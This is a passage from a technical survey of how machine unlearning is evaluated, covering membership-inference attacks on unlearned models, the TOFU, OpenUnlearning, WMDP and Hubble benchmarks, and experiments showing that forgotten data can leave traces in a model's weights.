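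LiRA compares the target model's confidence on an image with that of many models trained with the image and many trained without it. In the version for unlearning, the first group trains on the image and then unlearns it. Suppose the confidence scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 3 after unlearning and 2 for models that never saw the image. A score of 3.5 is then *e* (about 2.7) times as likely for a model in the first group as for one in the second. If the target model was equally likely to belong to either group beforehand, the probability that it trained on the image and then unlearned it is now 73%.

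Sepahvand and colleagues cite Hayes and colleagues as evidence that several unlearning methods fail against stronger attacks. A more recent attack, RULI, measures how well a method has removed each example and how exposed that example is. Like KLoM, these tests require training many models.

### When an attacker has both models

The definition of unlearning doesn't account for the possibility that users of an online service may have saved the original model's answers. Fu and colleagues built an attack for this situation. It sorts images into forgotten, retained and unseen ones, using the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to the correct label. A retained image might get 0.99 before and after deletion, an unseen one 0.70 both times, and a forgotten one 0.99 before and 0.70 after. The attacker trains similar models to learn the usual patterns.

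The next table shows the attack's overall F1 score, in per cent, for ResNet-18. Guessing would score about 33. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, and Sparsity is a method that prunes weights.

| | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 79.98 | 59.26 | 92.50 |
| SISA | 82.33 | 59.00 | 95.60 |
| Sparsity | 79.96 | 62.90 | 92.83 |
| SCRUB | 73.58 | 56.95 | 89.31 |
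| Gradient ascent | 74.89 | 56.88 | 82.92 |

The attack works very well against retraining and SISA, which are both exact unlearning methods. It does worse against SCRUB and gradient ascent, probably because they leave some forgotten images looking like retained ones. A low attack score can therefore mean that the method hasn't removed the data, and a high score doesn't mean that unlearning has failed.

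Deletion may also expose the people whose data remain. An older attack labelled 82% of the retained CIFAR-100 images as members of the training set before retraining and more than 90% afterwards. The paper gives the second figure as both 90.65% and 92.65%. The comparison covers only retained images, so the increase could also come from the attack labelling more images as members whether or not they were in the training set.

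Retraining is a good standard for what the new model contains, but it doesn't ensure privacy if somebody has kept the old model or its answers. Comparing the old and new models can reveal that a person asked for deletion, which nobody could have learned from either model alone. People who request deletion usually can't check that the provider retrained the model, and the provider's own record of retraining doesn't prove that their data was removed.

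Fu and colleagues tested three defences: giving users only the predicted label, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and differential privacy. All three weakened the attack, and dropout offered the best balance between privacy and accuracy. None of them can undo a service's earlier release of detailed probabilities.

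## What stands in for retraining when the model is a large language model?

Retraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes about half an hour, so researchers can train several reference models and compare them. Retraining a large language model even once is usually impractical. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, and nobody would repeat such a run to fulfill a single deletion request or check an unlearning method.

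Even with unlimited computation, it would often be unclear which data to leave out when retraining. A photograph is one file, but a fact about a person may appear in a news article, a forum post and many copies of an encyclopedia entry. The training data may also be undocumented, as Bushipaka and colleagues point out in *GRACE*, so finding every copy may be impossible. If ten documents stating the fact remain in the retain set, a retrained model will probably still learn it. In their study of sampling, Bushipaka and colleagues add that facts about famous people are especially hard to remove because they are so widespread.

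Most studies use one of two substitutes for retraining. Some add the forget set to the model's knowledge in a fine-tuning stage short enough to repeat without that data. Others aim for a fixed score instead of comparing against a retrained model. A few studies have pretrained smaller models both with and without the forget set.

### TOFU's invented authors

For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In an early version, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with "echoes" or "whispers" in the title, so the researchers specified details such as birthplace, birth year and genre in advance. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on all 4,000 pairs, which raised the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

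The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference is a retain-only model, which starts from the same pretrained weights and has the same fine-tuning without those authors. To compare it with an unlearned model, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for every forgotten question:

truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of the correct answer, reworded).

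One test of whether a model knows a fact divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of the correct one, after adjusting each for length. The test uses a reworded correct answer because fine-tuning makes the exact wording more likely whether or not the model knows the fact. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the correct one has 0.4, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that the model knows the answer.

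A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios from the two models by finding the largest difference between their cumulative distributions and converting it into a p-value, called forget quality. A low value means that the models are clearly different. A high value means only that the test found no clear difference, which is more likely with fewer questions, so the smallest task is the easiest to pass by this measure. With two forgotten authors and 40 questions, the distributions must differ by about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05, compared with about 10 points for 20 authors and 400 questions.

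Even so, all four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on the smallest task failed. With Llama-2-7B, forget quality never exceeded 0.01. On the larger tasks some models passed, but they had become nearly useless. A model that produces gibberish can pass because it assigns similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers. TOFU therefore also measures model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts. This mean is close to zero if any one score is.

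Later methods do much better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors, although with 40 questions the distributions could still differ by about 10 points. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the UNLEARN method scores above 0.1 on three families of models and keeps utility close to the original. A membership attack could still succeed on a model that passes this test, because the test uses only the ratio between right and wrong answers.

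TOFU lets researchers control the model's training data about each invented author. No web page mentions these authors, so the retain-only model can't have learned about them elsewhere, and it takes little computation to train. *FAME* (2025) uses the same design with invented actors and several languages.

TOFU can't measure how well a method removes pretraining data, because the model learns about the authors at the very end of its training, from one set of questions and answers, and the unlearning method receives the exact list of what to forget. Maini and colleagues chose this limitation deliberately. Unlearning is also hardly necessary in this setup, since a company could repeat the fine-tuning without the forgotten authors.

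### The OpenUnlearning scores

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, combined several benchmarks and methods in one code library. They score TOFU models from 0 to 1 on memorisation, privacy and utility. The memorisation score uses four measures of what the model still knows about the forget set:

- Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. If it needs the first four of ten tokens to produce the other six, the strength is 0.6.
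- Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it has all the correct tokens before them.
- Paraphrased probability is the probability of the correct answer in other words.
- The truth ratio is redefined as *p*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* is the probability of the reworded correct answer and *q* that of a wrong one.

The memorisation score is the harmonic mean of the four measures after each is subtracted from 1. Despite its name, a high score means that the model knows little about the forgotten authors.

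The privacy score uses four membership attacks, which try to distinguish forgotten examples from unseen ones. It is high if the attacks do about as well on the unlearned model as on the retain-only model. Dorna and colleagues generated more invented authors to serve as unseen examples. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a fluency measure from a classifier that detects gibberish. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three scores, so high scores on two can't make up for a total failure on the third.

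Dorna and colleagues chose the four memorisation measures after testing twelve candidates. They trained 30 models with the facts in question and 30 without, and checked how well each measure separated the two groups. They also recorded how the measures changed in about 400 unlearned models after relearning and after rounding the weights to 4 bits. Extraction strength did best overall. Membership attacks separated the groups well, but their results often changed after rounding. Rounding can't put forgotten facts back into a model, so a model that appears to remember more afterwards probably hadn't lost them.

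### GradDiff, NPO and RMU on TOFU

GradDiff is the name that language-model papers use for descent-ascent. NPO also pushes down the probability of the forgotten answers, but with less and less force. If *p* is the unlearned model's probability for a forgotten answer and *p*₀ the original model's, it minimises

(2/β) · ln[1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β],

plus the ordinary loss on retained data. The gradient of the first part is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2(*p*/*p*₀)^β / [1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β]. This factor starts at 1. Once an answer is a thousand times less likely than before, the factor is 0.06 if β is 0.5, but still 0.67 if β is 0.1. NPO therefore avoids the runaway updates of gradient ascent only if β is large enough. A variant, SimNPO, leaves out *p*₀ and adjusts for the length of the answer.

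RMU works on the features in one layer of the network. It minimises

‖φ(*f*) − *c*·*u*‖² + ‖φ(*r*) − φ₀(*r*)‖²,

averaged over forgotten texts *f* and retained texts *r*. Here φ and φ₀ are the features in the current and original models, *u* is a random vector, and *c* sets its size. Forgotten texts then produce features that mean nothing to the later layers, while retained texts keep their old features.

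Cai and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3.2-1B with two that perturb the weights, UAM and their own ROSU.

| | Overall | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Retain-only model | 0.61 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ROSU | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| UAM | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
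| NPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

GradDiff has by far the highest memorisation score, but the retain-only model scores only 0.35. The retain-only model was never trained on text about the forgotten authors, yet it can predict much of what an answer will look like. When asked which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, it can begin with her name, continue with "predominantly writes in the genre of" and perhaps predict the genre. After GradDiff, the model assigns a very low probability even to those easy words. Membership attacks then give very different results than they do on the retain-only model, and the privacy score drops to zero.

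*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes a similar problem in a controlled experiment that uses a retrained model as the reference. Methods could get good forgetting and retention scores by suppressing answers, which moved the model away from the reference. Task-vector negation, which subtracts an estimate of the weight change caused by the forget set, kept the model closer to the reference.

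### Too much forgetting can raise the score

The overall score penalises GradDiff, but it doesn't measure distance from the retain-only model. The privacy part compares the unlearned model with the retain-only model, whereas the memorisation part always rises with more forgetting, even beyond the retain-only model's 0.35. A model with scores of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.90 would get 0.77 overall, well above the retain-only model's 0.61. This also affects the ranking, because if RMU had the same memorisation score as the retain-only model, its overall score would fall from 0.54 to 0.47, below SimNPO's.

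Tuning makes the problem worse. Dorna and colleagues choose each method's settings by memorisation and utility alone, because in practice nobody has a retain-only model with which to calculate privacy. That is a realistic rule, but it favours excessive forgetting. When they ranked the methods by these two scores, GradDiff came first with 0.87. The retain-only model's own score would be 0.47, lower than those of six of the eight methods. (The published table gives it 0.58, which is its score with privacy included.)

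Cai and colleagues tried seven lengths for ROSU's shift in the weights, and the rule selected the one with the lowest privacy score, 0.74. The shortest shift matched the retain-only model on both privacy (1.00) and memorisation (0.35), and its utility, 0.81, was almost the same as the selected version's. ROSU can therefore come closer to the retain-only model than the main comparison suggests, but finding that setting required having the retain-only model to compare against.

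The differences among the leading methods are also small. In the earlier comparison by Dorna and colleagues, also on Llama-3.2-1B, SimNPO scored 0.53 and RMU 0.52. In the later comparison, SimNPO scored 0.49 and RMU 0.54. ROSU's lead of 0.04 over RMU is no larger than the change in SimNPO's score between the two studies.

### WMDP aims for guessing

The WMDP benchmark has no retrained model to compare against. Its 3,668 four-choice questions test hazardous knowledge that models have picked up during pretraining, in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The unlearning method receives texts on these subjects, but they needn't be the documents the model learned from. The target is 25% accuracy on the hazardous questions, the same as guessing, with no loss of general knowledge.

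Cai and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on the biology and cybersecurity questions. Their total distance is the gap between the unlearned and original models' scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, plus the gap between the unlearned model's score and 25% on each hazardous subject. For this task, UAM and ROSU calculate their losses from the features in one layer, much as RMU does, and change weights in only three layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the total distance in percentage points.

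| | General knowledge | Biology | Cybersecurity | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.1 | 63.7 | 44.0 | 57.7 |
| SCRUB | 51.2 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 56.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 | 10.1 |
| UAM | 56.4 | 29.3 | 23.3 | 7.7 |
| ROSU | 57.0 | 28.9 | 24.6 | 5.4 |

All three leading methods remove most of the measured knowledge and reduce general knowledge by less than two points. ROSU comes closest to the target, but on biology it beats UAM by about five of the roughly 1,200 questions. ROSU's 28.9% accuracy on those questions is about three standard deviations above what guessing would give, so a little of the knowledge remains or can be inferred.

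The general-knowledge score is essential because a broken model also scores at chance level on biology. When Cai and colleagues ran ROSU without its forgetting step, accuracy on biology was 25.1%, almost exactly on target, but accuracy on general knowledge fell to 25.2%.

This goal differs from removing particular training examples. A model pretrained without the hazardous documents would still learn ordinary biology from textbooks and articles, and could use it to rule out some wrong answers. Its accuracy would probably be above 25%, so an unlearned model that matched it would miss WMDP's target. In the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues, WMDP's goal is unlearning a whole subject, not untraining. Chance-level accuracy is a reasonable aim for a company that doesn't want its model to give dangerous help, wherever the knowledge came from. But it isn't evidence that the model resembles one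 that never read the material, and a four-choice test can miss knowledge that would appear in a longer answer.

### Pretraining with and without the forget set

Some researchers have trained true reference models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each model size and amount of data, they trained a standard model on web text and a "perturbed" model on almost the same text with added book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the additions, so that the standard model wouldn't learn the added texts from the web data.

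The standard model shows how a model behaves when it hasn't been trained on any of the added biographies. This makes it a much better, though imperfect, reference for pretraining data than TOFU's retain-only model. Because it lacks all the added texts, it can serve as a reference only for the forgotten biographies when the task is to forget some and keep others.

Wei and colleagues tested three methods. RMU and RR redirect internal features, while SatImp gives some tokens in the forget set more weight than others. None reached the target, and all three damaged performance on data the model was supposed to keep. These results are worse than the leading scores on TOFU might suggest, though the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. *SHRED* (2026) has since tested unlearning on two Hubble tasks, TOFU, MUSE and RWKU. All of these supply a retrained reference except RWKU,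 which tests whether models can forget famous people.

Hubble also gives a reason to be careful with results from fine-tuning. In six further models, Wei and colleagues added the texts at different stages of pretraining, and found that models can forget sensitive texts that they see only early on. TOFU's fictional author profiles are added last, through fine-tuning, so the model has no time to forget them. A method tuned on such recent memories may change the model more than is needed to remove older ones, or fail to remove facts that the model has seen many times in different words.

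*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used a smaller experiment to test whether matching a true reference is enough. The researchers pretrained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens to keep and a billion to forget. They trained a second model, with the same architecture, on only the tokens to keep. They then fine-tuned the first model until its outputs matched the second model's almost perfectly on both kinds of text. No unlearning method could be expected to do better on a comparison of outputs.

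Yet when both models trained on the forgotten text again, the matched model learned it significantly faster. Its weights must have kept information that didn't appear in its outputs. A network with random initial weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, relearned the text much more slowly. This suggests the remaining traces were in the weights inherited from the original model. Starting from random weights avoids these traces, but training a new network takes much of the computation that unlearning is supposed to save. The experiment removed half of the training data, so the difference might be smaller for one person's documents.

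Filtering the data before pretraining avoids these inherited traces. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes it as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Filtering can't help with a deletion request that arrives after training, but a filtered model could serve as the reference that WMDP lacks. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions would show how well a model can answer them from ordinary science alone, and therefore whether 25% is the right target.
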